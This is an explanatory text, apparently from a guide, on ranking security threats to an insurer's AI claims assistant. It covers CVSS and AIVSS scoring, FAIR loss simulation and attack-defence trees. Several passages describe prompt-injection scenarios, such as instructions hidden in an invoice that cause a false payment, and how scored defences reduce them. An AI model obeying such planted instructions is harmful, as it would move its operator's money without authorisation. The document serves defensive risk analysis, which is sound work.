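The team can also improve the arithmetic by adding the band numbers instead of multiplying them. Multiplying is hard to justify on tenfold scales, where moving up one band makes the expected loss about ten times larger. With addition, threats 1, 6, 8 and 12 all score 6, and their expected losses at the middle figures are fairly close, from about €6,000 to €19,000 a year if each exposed person counts as €100. Multiplication put threat 6 above threat 12, although threat 12 has the larger expected loss.

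Adding the scores still puts threats A and B in the wrong order, with totals of 7 and 6. The team therefore treats a difference of one as a near-tie and doesn't use it to rank threats. When each band spans a factor of ten, a threat that scores two points higher has the larger expected loss. This may not hold for threats in the open-ended bands or the top likelihood band, so the team checks those individually.

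Threat 3 comes first under this rule, with a total of 8. Its impact band has no upper limit, but a higher impact could only make the threat more serious. Threat 4 totals 5 and the other four total 6, so the team leaves those five unranked until it has better figures.

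## Scoring threats by severity formulas and by expected loss

The matrix left five of the insurer's threats unranked. The team could try to rank them by using severity scores, which many security tools supply ready-made, or by estimating what each threat would cost in an average year. Severity scores take minutes to produce, but they leave out much of what determines whether an attack happens and how much it costs.

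### How CVSS calculates a score

The best-known severity score is CVSS, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System. FIRST, an international association of incident response teams, maintains it. Under version 3.1 a rater answers eight questions about the flaw. FIRST's *CVSS v3.1 Specification Document* gives these values for seven of them:

| Factor | What the rater decides | Values |
|---|---|---|
| Attack vector (AV) | How close the attacker has to get | Network 0.85, adjacent network 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
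| Attack complexity (AC) | Whether success depends on conditions outside the attacker's control | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| Privileges required (PR) | What access the attacker needs beforehand | None 0.85, low 0.62 (0.68), high 0.27 (0.50) |
| User interaction (UI) | Whether somebody else has to do something | None 0.85, required 0.62 |
| Confidentiality, integrity, availability (C, I, A) | How badly the attack harms each one | High 0.56, low 0.22, none 0 |

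The eighth question, scope, is whether an attacker can use the flaw to harm parts of the system beyond the one that contains it. If so, the scope is "changed" and the values in brackets apply.

The first four factors give the exploitability, which measures how easy the flaw is to use. The last three give the impact. If the scope is unchanged, the formulas in NIST's *CVSS v3.1 Equations* are:

- Exploitability = 8.22 × AV × AC × PR × UI
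- Combined harm = 1 − (1 − C) × (1 − I) × (1 − A)
- Impact = 6.42 × combined harm
- Score = impact + exploitability, up to a maximum of 10, rounded up to one decimal place.

If the scope is changed, the impact is 7.52 × (combined harm − 0.029) − 3.25 × (combined harm − 0.02)¹⁵, and the rater multiplies the sum of impact and exploitability by 1.08. In both cases a flaw with no impact scores 0.

The flaw behind threat 2 is that the insurer's broker API checks only that a key is valid, so any broker's key opens the claims of every broker's clients. An attacker can reach the API over the internet and needs only an ordinary broker's key, with no special conditions or help. The attack reveals a great deal of private information but doesn't change anything or stop the service.

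1. Exploitability is 8.22 × 0.85 × 0.77 × 0.62 × 0.85 = 2.835.
2. Combined harm is 1 − (0.44 × 1 × 1) = 0.56.
3. Impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.595.
4. The total is 6.430, which rounds up to 6.5.

CVSS calls scores from 4.0 to 6.9 medium, from 7.0 to 8.9 high, and from 9.0 critical, so this flaw is medium.

Risk is usually calculated as likelihood multiplied by impact, but CVSS adds its exploitability and impact scores, so a flaw can score fairly high even if it is almost impossible to exploit. For example, a flaw that could do the maximum harm, but only if the attacker has physical access to the machine, administrator rights, unusual conditions and help from an unwitting employee, scores 6.0. That is only half a point below the broker API.

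NIST compared the formula with the opinions of the experts who maintain CVSS and found an average gap of 0.13 points. The formula therefore closely matches the experts' views of severity, but this is not evidence that high-scoring flaws lead to more attacks or larger losses.

### What version 4.0 changes

Version 4.0 has been available since November 1, 2023, according to Red Hat. The changes listed in FIRST's *Common Vulnerability Scoring System Version 4.0* include:

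- Raters no longer answer the scope question. They rate the harm to the vulnerable system and to other systems separately.
- A new question, attack requirements, covers conditions that must already exist in the target.
- User interaction is now either passive, such as opening an ordinary web page, or active, such as dismissing a warning.
- A label shows which information went into a score. CVSS-B, for example, uses only the basic questions, while CVSS-BTE also uses threat information and details of the user's own environment.

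The separate ratings suit AI systems that depend on outside services. A flaw in the insurer's gateway might do little harm to the gateway itself but expose keys to both model services, and version 4.0 records each kind of harm separately.

FIRST (2023) also dropped the addition formula. It sorted the possible combinations of answers into 270 groups and asked experts to compare them. Software now uses six sets of rules, described by the vulnerability research centre CERT/CC, to place a flaw in a group, and then looks up the score in a table. If the rater supplies no threat or environmental information, the calculation uses worst-case values, so a basic score is often higher than one a team has adjusted for its own system.

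### How much raters disagree

The CVSS calculation always gives the same result for the same answers, but people often answer differently. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, surveyed 196 people who had been using CVSS at work for an average of 6.5 years. Each participant rated four real flaws or security weaknesses using version 3.1.

Participants had the most trouble with scope, and one likened people's answers to coin tosses. For each of the five flaws whose scope answers the researchers examined, about 60% of participants chose "unchanged" and 40% chose "changed". The split was almost the same whichever answer the official guidance supported.

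Participants also disagreed about whether an attack on Google Chrome came through the network (about 70%) or was local (30%). In a common attack on websites, malicious code runs whenever somebody visits an infected page. Only 58% of participants gave the official answer, that the visit counts as user interaction.

Individual participants were also inconsistent over time. When 59 of them rated two of the same flaws again nine months later, 68% put at least one in a different severity band. Altogether, 51 of the 118 repeated ratings changed band.

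Participants who had used CVSS for more years were not more accurate. Those who consulted the official documents while scoring did better, but about 30% of participants had never read them. Most participants knew that CVSS was inconsistent and still considered it useful.

These disagreements can change what a company fixes first. Three people could reasonably score the insurer's broker API like this:

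| Rater's view | Score | Severity |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker needs a broker's key, and only the API's own data is at risk | 6.5 | Medium |
| Stealing the key is part of the attack, so the attacker needs no access beforehand | 7.5 | High |
| The document store counts as a separate part, so the scope is changed | 7.7 | High |

Version 4.0 removes the question that caused the most disagreement, but Wunder and colleagues did not test it, so their study doesn't show whether it is more consistent overall. The insurer can have two people score each flaw separately, with the documentation open, and write down the reason for each answer. When the scores differ, the reasons will usually show that the raters imagined different attacks.

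### Do the scores separate attacks on language models?

CVSS was designed for ordinary software flaws. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, 2024) tested whether CVSS, DREAD, OWASP's Risk Rating and SSVC could distinguish between attacks on language models. DREAD averages scores out of 10 for damage, reproducibility, exploitability, affected users and discoverability. Microsoft introduced it in the early 2000s and later abandoned it because people's ratings were too inconsistent. SSVC replaces a numerical score with a decision about how soon to act.

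The researchers collected 56 attacks from published research, eight each of seven types, including prompt injection, model extraction and data poisoning. Three AI systems, GPT-4o, Llama 3.2 and Perplexity AI, rated every attack. The researchers averaged the ratings, checked the reasoning behind them, and then measured how much the answers varied within each type of attack.

Many answers hardly varied from attack to attack. The CVSS attack vector was "network" for 55 of the 56 attacks, and the SSVC answer on whether a working attack existed was "proof of concept" for 53. DREAD's damage ratings were mostly 7, 8 or 9. Attack complexity was the only CVSS question whose answers varied much among attacks of the same type. Mansour Bahar and Wazan concluded that the existing systems are inadequate for attacks on language models.

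The ratings support a weaker conclusion. Attacks of the same type have a lot in common, but their CVSS totals still varied for some types. The eight prompt injections scored from 5.9 to 9.3. The jailbreaks that need no access to a model's weights scored from 5.4 to 8.2 in the paper, though the printed answers for the lowest one work out to 3.7. The model extraction attacks received only two different scores, 6.8 and 8.6.

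The AI raters are another weakness. The researchers tested them on nine older software flaws, and their CVSS scores matched the official ones exactly for seven. Those official scores were public, so they may have been in the models' training data. The models also made mistakes on the new attacks. Llama at first counted the attacker as the "user" when rating user interaction, and GPT-4o gave two different attacks identical ratings until the researchers asked it to distinguish them.

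A more basic problem is that an attack in a research paper has no particular victim. Natanzi and Tang point out that the same text can be harmless in an isolated chatbot but dangerous in an agent that can change a database. The insurer can therefore learn little about its own system from a score that covers every system.

### OWASP's score for AI agents

OWASP's AI Vulnerability Scoring System (AIVSS) is meant to account for what an AI system can do. The project published version 0.8 in March 2026, according to *OWASP AIVSS Project Announces the Release of v0.8 Scoring System* (Huang, 2026). AIVSS starts with a CVSS 4.0 score and raises it based on how much freedom the agent has.

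The rater gives the agent 0, 0.5 or 1 on each of ten factors:

- acting without human approval
- access to powerful tools
- control through ordinary language
- use of information about its surroundings
- unpredictable behaviour
- reasoning that people can't inspect
- memory between sessions
- changing identities or permissions
- working with other agents
- changing its own instructions or code.

The score then comes from two formulas:

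- Uplift = (10 − CVSS) × (sum of the factors ÷ 10) × threat multiplier
- AIVSS = (CVSS + uplift) × mitigation factor

The threat multiplier is 1 if attackers are already exploiting the flaw, 0.97 if someone has shown how to exploit it, and 0.5 if the attack is only theoretical. The mitigation factor is 1 for weak defences, 0.83 for partial ones and 0.67 for strong ones.

Suppose the team gives a CVSS score of 6.0 to the weakness behind threat 4, in which instructions hidden in an invoice cause a false payment. The assistant scores 1 for each of two factors, because it can pay without approval and ordinary language controls its tools. It scores 0.5 each for memory, tool use, awareness of its surroundings, unpredictability and difficulty of inspection, and 0 for the rest, for a total of 4.5. The uplift is 4 × 0.45 × 0.97 = 1.75, and with weak defences the final score is 7.7, or high. Partial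 defences would lower it to 6.4, or medium.

A chatbot with no tools might have a factor sum of 2. If it also started from a CVSS score of 6.0, it would score 6.8, less than a point below an assistant that can pay out the insurer's money. A careful rater would probably give the chatbot a lower CVSS score, but then CVSS would account for much of the difference that the ten factors are meant to capture.

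OWASP warns against averaging AIVSS scores or ranking flaws by decimals within a severity band. It treats 9.4 and 9.7 as equivalent, but 6.8 and 7.2 as meaningfully different because they fall in different bands. AIVSS therefore shares the risk matrix's problem with boundaries between bands. OWASP also describes the 0.67 value for strong defences as provisional. The designers chose it by agreement and plan to adjust it as organisations report results.

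AIVSS is most useful for choosing a remedy. If a minor flaw gets a high score because the agent has so much freedom, OWASP recommends restricting the agent before working on the flaw. For threat 4, the insurer could require a person to approve payments, since it can't expect to block every hidden instruction.

### Why severity is not risk

FIRST, which maintains CVSS, says that CVSS measures severity and that nobody should use it to measure risk. But 56% of the CVSS users surveyed by Wunder and colleagues said they used it in risk assessments.

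The basic formula has no term for how many people want to carry out an attack or what they would gain from it. The broker API scores 6.5 whether two companies or 2,000 hold keys. It could also score 6.5 whether the store contains 500 medical reports or 150,000, because both could be rated "high" for confidentiality, which is the top rating.

Optional environmental ratings help a little. The broker API's score rises to 8.3 if the insurer marks confidentiality as especially important and falls to 4.7 if it marks confidentiality as unimportant. Only 55% of survey participants used any of the optional scores at work. The ratings don't account for attackers' motives. A separate system, EPSS, estimates the chance that attackers will use a known software flaw, so it doesn't cover stolen keys or forgotten supplier accounts.

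For the same reason, CVSS is a poor guide to threat 1, the theft of the managed endpoint's key. The endpoint's software can work perfectly and still accept the key from a thief. The medium rating from Moia and colleagues does not reflect that key theft would be one of the most likely attacks on the insurer.

### Expected loss

Expected loss is the yearly probability of an attack multiplied by its cost. It is an average over many imagined years, so the loss in any one year can differ from it. The best-known method for estimating expected loss in security is FAIR (Factor Analysis of Information Risk), which the security executive Jack Jones devised.

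FAIR breaks the estimate into four parts: how often somebody will try the attack, what share of the attempts will succeed, how much the organisation will lose directly, and how much more it will lose through the reactions of others, such as fines or departing customers. The team estimates each part as a range. A computer then picks a value from every range, calculates a year's loss, and repeats this thousands of times, a technique called Monte Carlo simulation.

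When someone steals model access, the direct loss is mainly the usage bill. If a thief runs up $120,000 a day, or $5,000 an hour, for thirty hours, the bill comes to $150,000. Heavy use lasted thirty hours in a case that Wiz described in October.

The assumed daily rate seems realistic for a bad case, since Sysdig's estimates and Mandiant's cases both passed $100,000 a day at the worst. The largest bills, of about $1 million, would take a little over eight days to build up at the assumed rate. The estimate therefore depends heavily on how soon somebody notices the theft.

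The number of calls gives another check on the bill. About 720,000 calls succeeded in the October case, so a $150,000 bill would mean about 21 cents per call. That is plausible for long prompts to an expensive model but far too high for short questions to a cheap one. At one cent per call, the bill would have been $7,200.

The insurer's team estimates with 90% confidence that a theft costs between $5,000 and $500,000. The geometric mean of this range, the same kind of midpoint the team used for the matrix, is $50,000. This is close to the matrix's €40,000, and the range is so wide that the exchange rate hardly matters. The team left the $1 million bills outside the range because investigators mostly see the worst cases. It reuses its range of 6% to 38% for the annual probability of a theft.

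To see how the method treats a different kind of threat, the team does the same for threat 12, in which an attacker disables the cloud account. It uses a probability of 0.2% to 2% and a loss of $1 million to $9 million. In both simulations, the computer draws values from a lognormal distribution, a lopsided curve in which most values are fairly low and a few are very high. Ten thousand simulated years give roughly these results:

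| Result | Threat 1: stolen key | Threat 12: disabled cloud account |
|---|---|---|
| Years with no loss | 8,230 | 9,920 |
| Years with a loss over $100,000 | 550 | 80 |
| Years with a loss over $1 million | 30 | 80 |
| Average loss per year | $24,000 | $30,000 |

The two threats have similar average losses, but the insurer could probably pay for a stolen key out of its normal budget, whereas a disabled cloud account would almost always cost it millions. A company that could not survive such a loss should rank threat 12 first even if its average loss were somewhat lower.

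The average for threat 1 is also far above $7,500, the product of its middle probability (15%) and its middle loss ($50,000). Most thefts in the simulation cost less than the average theft, but a few very large bills raise the average considerably. A team that considers only typical cases will therefore underestimate threats that can occasionally be very expensive.

Unlike a severity score, the simulation can also estimate how much a remedy would save. If the insurer could reliably cut off the key once the bill reached $20,000, the average yearly loss from threat 1 would fall to about $3,000. The cut-off would also stop the claims assistant, so the team would have to add the cost of that outage to that figure.

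### Are the inputs only guesses?

Many of these inputs are guesses, and running a simulation 10,000 times doesn't make them more accurate. If the team raises only the top of its loss range for threat 1, from $500,000 to $1 million, the average yearly loss almost doubles, to about $46,000, and threat 1 moves ahead of threat 12. Reporting the original $24,000 without the range would make the estimate look much more certain than it is.

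Supporters of expected loss reply that severity scores and matrices contain guesses too, and that a range can at least be tested, unlike a rating of "medium". Someone who gives many ranges, each with 90% confidence, is well calibrated if about nine in ten contain the true answer.

In calibration training, participants give 90% ranges for questions with known answers, such as the length of a river, then see how many of their ranges contain the answer and try again. Even ten questions can reveal serious overconfidence, since a well-calibrated person would get six or fewer right only about 1% of the time.

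Training improves people's estimates but doesn't eliminate overconfidence. For *A Progress Report on the Training of Probability Assessors* (1982), Alpert and Raiffa asked students for ranges that had a 98% chance of containing the correct answer. Feedback cut the number of misses by a little under half, but the students still missed roughly ten times as often as they should have. In *Developing Expert Political Judgment* (2016), Chang, Chen and colleagues found that less than an hour of training made people's forecasts of world events 6% to 11% more accurate than those of an untrained group.

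Neither study tested estimates of losses from cyberattacks. Someone who learns to give sensible ranges for questions about rivers may still be overconfident about cyberattacks. The insurer would also have to wait many years to find out whether a 1% yearly probability was right. It can get faster feedback by also forecasting things it can soon count, such as how many exposed keys its next code scan will find, or how many malicious releases of its gateway software will appear in six months.

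The simulation also shows which guess to replace first. For threat 1, the largest possible bill matters most, and the insurer can learn a lot about it by asking the cloud provider whether the account has a hard spending limit or only sends a warning.

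## Building and calculating attack trees

The insurer's team simulated the theft of the endpoint's key as a single event, although a thief could get the key in several ways. An attack tree is a diagram of those ways. The attacker's goal goes at the top, and each level below breaks it into smaller steps, down to the leaves, which are simple enough to estimate. The team then works up from the leaves to calculate a figure for the goal.

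### How a tree works

Attack trees grew out of fault trees, which engineers have used since about 1960 to trace how machines fail. Schneier (1999), in *Attack Trees*, explained the idea using a safe. A thief can pick the lock, learn the combination, cut the safe open, or install it badly so that it opens easily later. The thief needs only one of these, so they sit below an OR node. One way to learn the combination is to eavesdrop, which requires listening to a conversation and getting the owner to say the combination aloud. Those two steps sit below an AND node because the thief needs both.

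Schneier began by marking each leaf as possible or impossible. An OR node is possible if any step below it is, and an AND node only if all of them are. In the example, the only possible attacks were cutting the safe open and bribing the owner.

The owner can learn more by assigning a cost to each step. An OR node costs as much as the cheapest step below it, and an AND node costs the sum of its steps. If the contents are worth $100,000, the owner can disregard attacks that would cost a thief more than that. Among the attacks that need no special equipment, the cheapest was a $20,000 bribe. Making one attack more expensive helps only until another becomes the cheapest. Schneier supposed that higher pay for the person who knows the combination would raise the price of a bribe to $80,000, but the cost of the cheapest attack rose only to $60,000, because the thief could threaten that person instead.

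Schneier also drew a tree for PGP, a program that encrypts email. The tree included much easier ways to read somebody's email than breaking the encryption, such as recording what the person typed, yet people worried about whether to use keys of 1,024 or 2,048 bits.

Some attacks work only if the steps happen in a certain order. Analysts model these with a sequential AND, or SAND. *Attack Trees with Sequential Conjunction* (Jhawar, Kordy and colleagues, 2015) formally defined SAND, which analysts had used informally for years. In the paper's example, an attacker wants full control of a file server. One route is to use a flaw in the file-transfer service to upload a list of trusted machines, run commands from one of those machines as an ordinary user, and then exploit a flaw on the server to gain full control. This route needs a SAND because each step depends on the one before. Another route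 uses flaws in the login service and in a software library, which the attacker can exploit in either order, so an ordinary AND is enough.

The total time for an attack depends on whether its steps must be done in order. If two steps take two hours and five hours, an attacker who can work on both at once needs five hours, but one who has to finish the first before starting the second needs seven.

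| Figure on each leaf | OR node | AND node | SAND node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost to the attacker | Cheapest step | Sum of the steps | Sum of the steps |
| Time needed | Quickest step | Slowest step, if the attacker can work on all at once | Sum of the steps |
| Probability | 1 minus the chance that every step fails | Product of the probabilities | Product, with each step estimated as if the earlier ones had succeeded |

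The probability rules for OR and AND nodes assume that the steps are independent, meaning that the success of one does not change the probability of the others.

### The insurer's tree

The team draws a tree for the goal "outsider uses our paid model access". This is slightly broader than threat 1, because an intruder could send requests through the gateway without ever seeing the key. Trees don't need special software. As *Consistent and Compatible Modelling of Cyber Intrusions and Incident Response* (2025) points out, people often write them as indented text:

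- **Outsider uses our paid model access (OR): 11.5%**
  - Intruder sends requests through the gateway (AND): 3%
    - The gateway is exposed to the internet: 10%
    - The gateway does not require a login: 30%
  - Thief takes a key from a provider: 4%
  - Thief finds a key leaked in code: 5%

The leaf figures are invented and cover one year. The 5% for leaked code is the bottom of the range the team gave earlier for its repository. The 30% is about three times the share of exposed LiteLLM gateways that Wiz could enter. The team chose a higher figure because its gateway is meant for internal use, and staff may have thought it didn't need a login.

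The gateway branch uses AND instead of SAND because the order makes no difference. An administrator could turn off the login in March and expose the gateway in June, or the other way round. The team assumes somebody will find and use the gateway once both are true.

1. The chance that the gateway is exposed and has no login is 0.10 × 0.30 = 0.03.
2. The chances that each of the three routes fails are therefore 0.97, 0.96 and 0.95.
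3. The chance that all three fail is 0.97 × 0.96 × 0.95 = 0.885.
4. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.885 = 0.115, or 11.5%.

The team can now see what each repair would achieve by taking out one branch at a time.

| Change | Likelihood in one year |
|---|---|
| No change | 11.5% |
| No key leaks in code | 6.9% |
| No thief takes a key from a provider | 7.9% |
| The gateway always requires a login | 8.8% |

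Keeping keys out of code helps most. Requiring a login helps least, but it may be the easiest repair because the insurer controls the gateway and needs to fix only one of the two steps below an AND node. The insurer can't do much about a provider's security.

The ranking depends on the guessed probabilities. If the chance of a leak in code were 20%, the top of the team's earlier range, the total would be 25.5%, and that branch would account for most of it.

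The assumption of independence is also doubtful for the gateway. One careless installation could both expose it and leave out the login, so the chance of both could be as high as 10% instead of 3%. The team can avoid this error by estimating the second leaf as the chance that the gateway has no login, given that it is exposed.

### Different answers from the same tree

Software for analysing attack trees may not report 11.5% for this tree. *An ontological lens on attack trees* (2025) lists the maximal probability of a successful attack among the usual measures. Under that measure, an OR node takes the value of its most likely step, so the insurer's tree would come to 5%. The paper also warns that researchers have published several incompatible definitions of what a tree means and how to calculate with it.

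Maximal probability suits a single attacker who tries only the best route. Over a year, the insurer faces many attackers who may try different routes, so it needs the chance that at least one attacker succeeds.

Ranking the routes by cost can give yet another order. Suppose scanning the internet for gateways costs €100, and using one without a login costs nothing more. A contractor's stolen login to the code repository costs €1,000, and breaking into a provider costs €20,000. The gateway is then the cheapest route, although it is the least likely of the three. The cost is calculated as if the gateway were exposed, while the probability includes the 97% chance that the route is closed.

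The calculation also assigns the full €20,000 cost of a break-in to one victim. A thief who takes 200 customers' keys in a single break-in spends only €100 per customer. This makes providers much more attractive targets than they appear in the insurer's tree, and is consistent with the attacks on developer platforms in October 2026.

Trees are harder to calculate when the same step appears in more than one place. Suppose an attack required a file from the repository and a setting from the gateway, and one stolen login opened both. Working up from the leaves would count the €1,000 login twice. *Efficient and Generic Algorithms for Quantitative Attack Tree Analysis* (2022) shows that the usual calculation fails for trees with shared branches and that the general problem is NP-hard, which means no known method is fast for every large tree. For a small tree, the team can list every complete attack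 and count each step in it once.

### Adding defences

An attack-defence tree also includes the defender's actions. Each attack node can have one defence node attached to it, which can branch into several defences. A defence node can also have an attack attached to it.

*Evaluating the understandability and user acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2025) uses the theft of the Mona Lisa as an example. A thief can enter the Louvre by a door or a window. The museum can secure the door with an alarm or with cameras. The thief can disable the alarm, but only with both a username and a password.

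The insurer could set the managed endpoint to accept its key only from the gateway's address. This would block both keys stolen from a provider and keys leaked in code, so the team groups those two routes under a new node, "thief uses a stolen key", with a probability of 8.8%, and attaches the defence there. A thief could still get round the restriction by breaking into the gateway and sending requests from it, so the team places that attack below the defence.

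If the restriction stops nine out of ten thieves, the new node falls to 0.88% and the whole tree to 3.9%. None of the three repairs in the table would reduce the risk as much. The insurer would first have to stop the monitoring company from using the same key, since the company's requests come from a different address.

### Attack trees for a healthcare assistant

*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) applies attack-defence trees to the same healthcare assistant that it scores with a risk matrix. It draws one tree for each of three attack goals: interfering with medical procedures, leaking patients' records, and disrupting access to those records. The trees have 15 main branches in total, which cover ordinary intrusions, attacks on the model itself, and attacks through prompts.

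Most branches have two stages joined by a SAND. The preconditions are the ways in which an attacker could get into position, for example by taking over a doctor's computer. The execution is what the attacker does next, such as sending a malicious prompt. Nagaraja and Bahsi scored the stages as follows:

1. They matched each leaf to a published software flaw that works in a similar way and used that flaw's CVSS exploitability score. If several flaws matched, they chose the easiest to exploit. If none did, they adapted the answers for a similar flaw.
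2. An OR node takes the highest score below it, because an attacker will choose the easiest option. An AND node takes the lowest, because the hardest step limits the attack.
3. If most of the preconditions have low attack complexity, the execution counts as low complexity too. Otherwise it counts as high. The other CVSS answers for the execution stay the same.
4. A SAND node takes the lower of the two stages' scores, which becomes the score for the whole path.
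5. They added the impact once, at the goal.

The last rule prevents double counting. Taking over a doctor's computer is equally difficult whether it leads to a wrong treatment or a leaked record, and only the resulting harm differs.

### The prompt injection path

Nagaraja and Bahsi listed five preconditions for prompt injection. They then chose defences for each and worked out how far these would lower its score.

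| Precondition | Score | Defence | Score with defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker takes over a user's computer | 3.89 | Tie each session to an approved device | 1.62 |
| Attacker takes over a user's account | 2.84 | Stronger login checks and shorter sessions | 0.71 |
| An authorised user is malicious | 2.84 | Narrower permissions for users | 1.23 |
| Attacker intercepts the web session | 2.22 | Stricter encryption and certificate checks | 1.62 |
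| Attacker steals an API key | 2.07 | Narrower permissions for keys | 0.90 |

Without defences, the highest of the five scores is 3.89. Four of the five have low complexity, so the malicious prompt also counts as low complexity and scores 3.89. The lower of the two stage scores is therefore also 3.89. An attack on medical procedures mainly damages the integrity of information, which adds 3.60 for impact. The total rounds up to 7.5.

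Nagaraja and Bahsi then compared four sets of defences. They rated the cost of each defence from 1 (a minor change of settings) to 4 (an organisation-wide programme).

| Defences | Preconditions | Execution | Whole path | Base score | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.89 | 3.89 | 3.89 | 7.5 | – |
| Protect users' computers only | 2.84 | 3.89 | 2.84 | 6.5 | 3 |
| Harden all the preconditions | 1.62 | 2.22 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–3 |
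| Guardrails on prompts only | 3.89 | 2.22 | 2.22 | 5.9 | 1–3 |
| Harden all the preconditions and require human approval | 1.62 | 1.62 | 1.62 | 5.3 | 2–4 |

The guardrails clean up text before the model reads it, keep instructions separate from data, and block attempts to override the model's rules. They achieve more than protecting users' computers does, because protecting the computers still leaves the attacker four other ways in.

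Once the hospital has hardened all the preconditions, adding human approval doesn't lower the path's score any further. Approval cuts the execution score from 2.22 to 1.62, which only matches the preconditions' existing score. Nagaraja and Bahsi consider this a strength of the method because it helps a team avoid paying for two controls that achieve the same reduction. They would still keep approval as a last resort for actions with serious consequences.

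They did not test approval and guardrails without hardened preconditions, but by their formula that combination would also score 1.62. A hospital that could not secure every doctor's computer could therefore reach the same score by having a person check risky actions, although this would take more staff time.

A second path, in which an attacker interferes with the program that assigns tasks, gave a similar result. Restricting which tasks the program may run and checking the data passed between them lowered the score from 3.89 to 1.62. Hardening all the preconditions also lowered it to 1.62, as did combining the hardening with the other two measures.

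### How well the scores rank attacks

Before any defences, 13 of the 15 branches have a base score of 7.5. The exceptions are intercepting a web session, at 5.9, and flooding the model with prompts, at 6.5. The method therefore gives little basis for deciding which attack to deal with first.

Nagaraja and Bahsi attribute the ties to their choice of attacks. Most can be carried out over a network and need no special conditions, existing access or help from a user. Achieving any one goal also causes only one kind of serious harm, so the impact score is always 3.60. CVSS allows only a few values for each metric, and version 3.1 cannot record some problems specific to AI services, such as an agent that runs up costs by repeating a task endlessly.

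The rule for OR nodes makes ties even more likely. The highest possible exploitability score in CVSS 3.1 is 3.89, and a branch reaches it as soon as it has one very easy precondition and one very easy execution step. Adding alternative attack paths can't raise the branch's score after that.

Nagaraja and Bahsi warn readers not to treat attacks with the same score as equivalent. They recommend using the trees to see where each attack could be stopped and the scores to compare defences. This use of their results is sensible but falls short of one of their aims. Mansour Bahar and Wazan had criticised CVSS for missing differences between attacks on language models when it rates them one by one. Nagaraja and Bahsi expected that scoring whole paths would reveal those differences, but they appear mostly after defences are added.

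Taking the lowest score at AND and SAND nodes also ignores how many steps an attack needs. An attack with five independent steps, each with a 50% chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time, but the lowest-score rule gives it the same score as an attack with one such step.

In the insurer's tree, for example, taking the lowest figure at the AND node and the highest at the OR node would give 10% for both the gateway branch and the whole tree. The gateway would then look like the most likely route, although multiplying the probabilities makes it the least likely. Exploitability scores are not probabilities, so Nagaraja and Bahsi could not simply have multiplied them. But they do use the path's score to estimate its likelihood, which depends on the number of steps.

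The rule for complexity has a different fault. When equal numbers of preconditions have high and low complexity, Nagaraja and Bahsi count the execution as high complexity and call this choice conservative. But a conservative assumption in security normally overstates the danger, and this one lowers the score because high complexity makes an attack look harder.

One of the paper's examples shows the problem with the tie rule. An attack has two possible preconditions, both with low complexity. When a defence raises the complexity of one, the result is a tie, and the score for the execution falls from 2.84 to 1.62. Yet the attacker can still use the other precondition, which is as easy as before. Counting a tie as low complexity would fix this example. A better rule would use the complexity of the precondition the attacker is most likely to choose, because an attacker can take an easy route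 even if most routes are difficult. The results for prompt injection don't depend on the tie rule, because five preconditions can't split evenly.

Stolen API keys score 2.07, the lowest of the five preconditions. This score is the hardest to reconcile with recent attacks, because stolen keys dominated the incidents of autumn 2026. It is based on a software flaw that an attacker can exploit only with some existing access and a user's help. A thief who finds a key in a code repository or takes it from a provider may need neither.

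In the healthcare tree, the thief uses the key to send harmful prompts to a medical assistant, while most of the thieves in autumn 2026 wanted free use of a model. A low score could be reasonable if few people want to harm patients this way. But the score doesn't measure motive, and a team that copied it into a tree about stolen model access would badly underestimate the most common attack.

An OR node takes only the highest score, so a hospital could remove the risk of key theft and the path would still score 3.89. Nagaraja and Bahsi also give no credit for storing keys in a secure vault or replacing them often, because these measures don't make a single successful attack more difficult. They say that such measures, like monitoring and logging, still reduce risk by limiting what happens afterwards. For stolen keys, that may be their main benefit. In the October case that Wiz traced, replacing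 the key within the first four days would have prevented most of the loss.

The insurer can borrow the structure of these trees, especially the separation of preconditions from execution. It is better off using its own yearly probabilities for the leaves, even rough ones, because it can multiply them, combine several routes and later compare them with what happened.

### Can people build and read attack trees?

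A tree is only useful if the people who have to act on it can follow it. *Assessing the Understandability and Acceptance of Attack-Defense Trees for Modelling Security Requirements* (Broccia, ter Beek and colleagues, 2024) describes the first experiment to test this. Twenty-five students and researchers watched a short training video, then answered questions about trees and changed some themselves, for example by adding steps to a tree about burgling a house.

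In an experiment by Broccia and colleagues, participants answered 91% of questions about realistic attack trees correctly, but only 61% of the changes they made to trees were right. Some had trouble with the online drawing tool, so the researchers repeated the experiment on paper with a new group of 49, nearly all computer engineering students. Scores for changing a tree rose to 75%, still well below the 92% for reading one.

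All but one or two of these participants had a technical background, which many managers lack. *A limited technical background is sufficient for attack-defense tree acceptability* (Schiele and Gadyatskaya, 2025) compared 53 computer science students with 49 students who mostly studied law, governance or policy. The computer science students averaged three years of programming experience, and the others averaged two and a half months. Both groups had the same 90-minute lecture, then took a quiz and drew trees at home.

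| Quiz topic | Law, governance and policy students | Computer science students |
|---|---|---|
| The top node | 91% | 89% |
| Leaves | 40% | 70% |
| Defence nodes | 51% | 61% |
| Attack vectors | 34% | 45% |
| Levels of abstraction | 26% | 37% |

Schiele and Gadyatskaya concluded that people with little technical background can use attack-defence trees effectively. The more and less technical groups performed similarly in most of the tests, and both considered the trees a good way to communicate. However, neither group answered even half of the questions on attack vectors or levels of abstraction correctly. Their scores on leaves also differed by a statistically significant amount, although the paper's text describes the groups as equivalent on all five topics. This difference matters for ranking threats because teams put their estimates on the leaves.

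The students did better at drawing trees. Given a written description of an attack, 57 of 89 produced a tree that matched the original on seven counts, such as the numbers of attack nodes and AND nodes. Most of the others made only small errors. But matching counts don't prove that every step was in the right place, and the students had four weeks to finish the assignment.

When students chose their own scenarios, the researchers judged about two-thirds of the trees largely complete, and only about half broke the attack down in a largely meaningful way. The volunteers had higher course grades than the students who did not take part, so a typical group might do somewhat worse.

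An earlier experiment by Lallie, Debattista and Bal found that people with a computer science background did much better than others. Schiele and Gadyatskaya suspect that this was partly because of the experiment's labels, one of which read "sshd_bof(1,2)". They chose trees without specialist terms for their own quiz. The insurer can do the same by writing "the gateway does not require a login" on a leaf instead of the name of a software setting.

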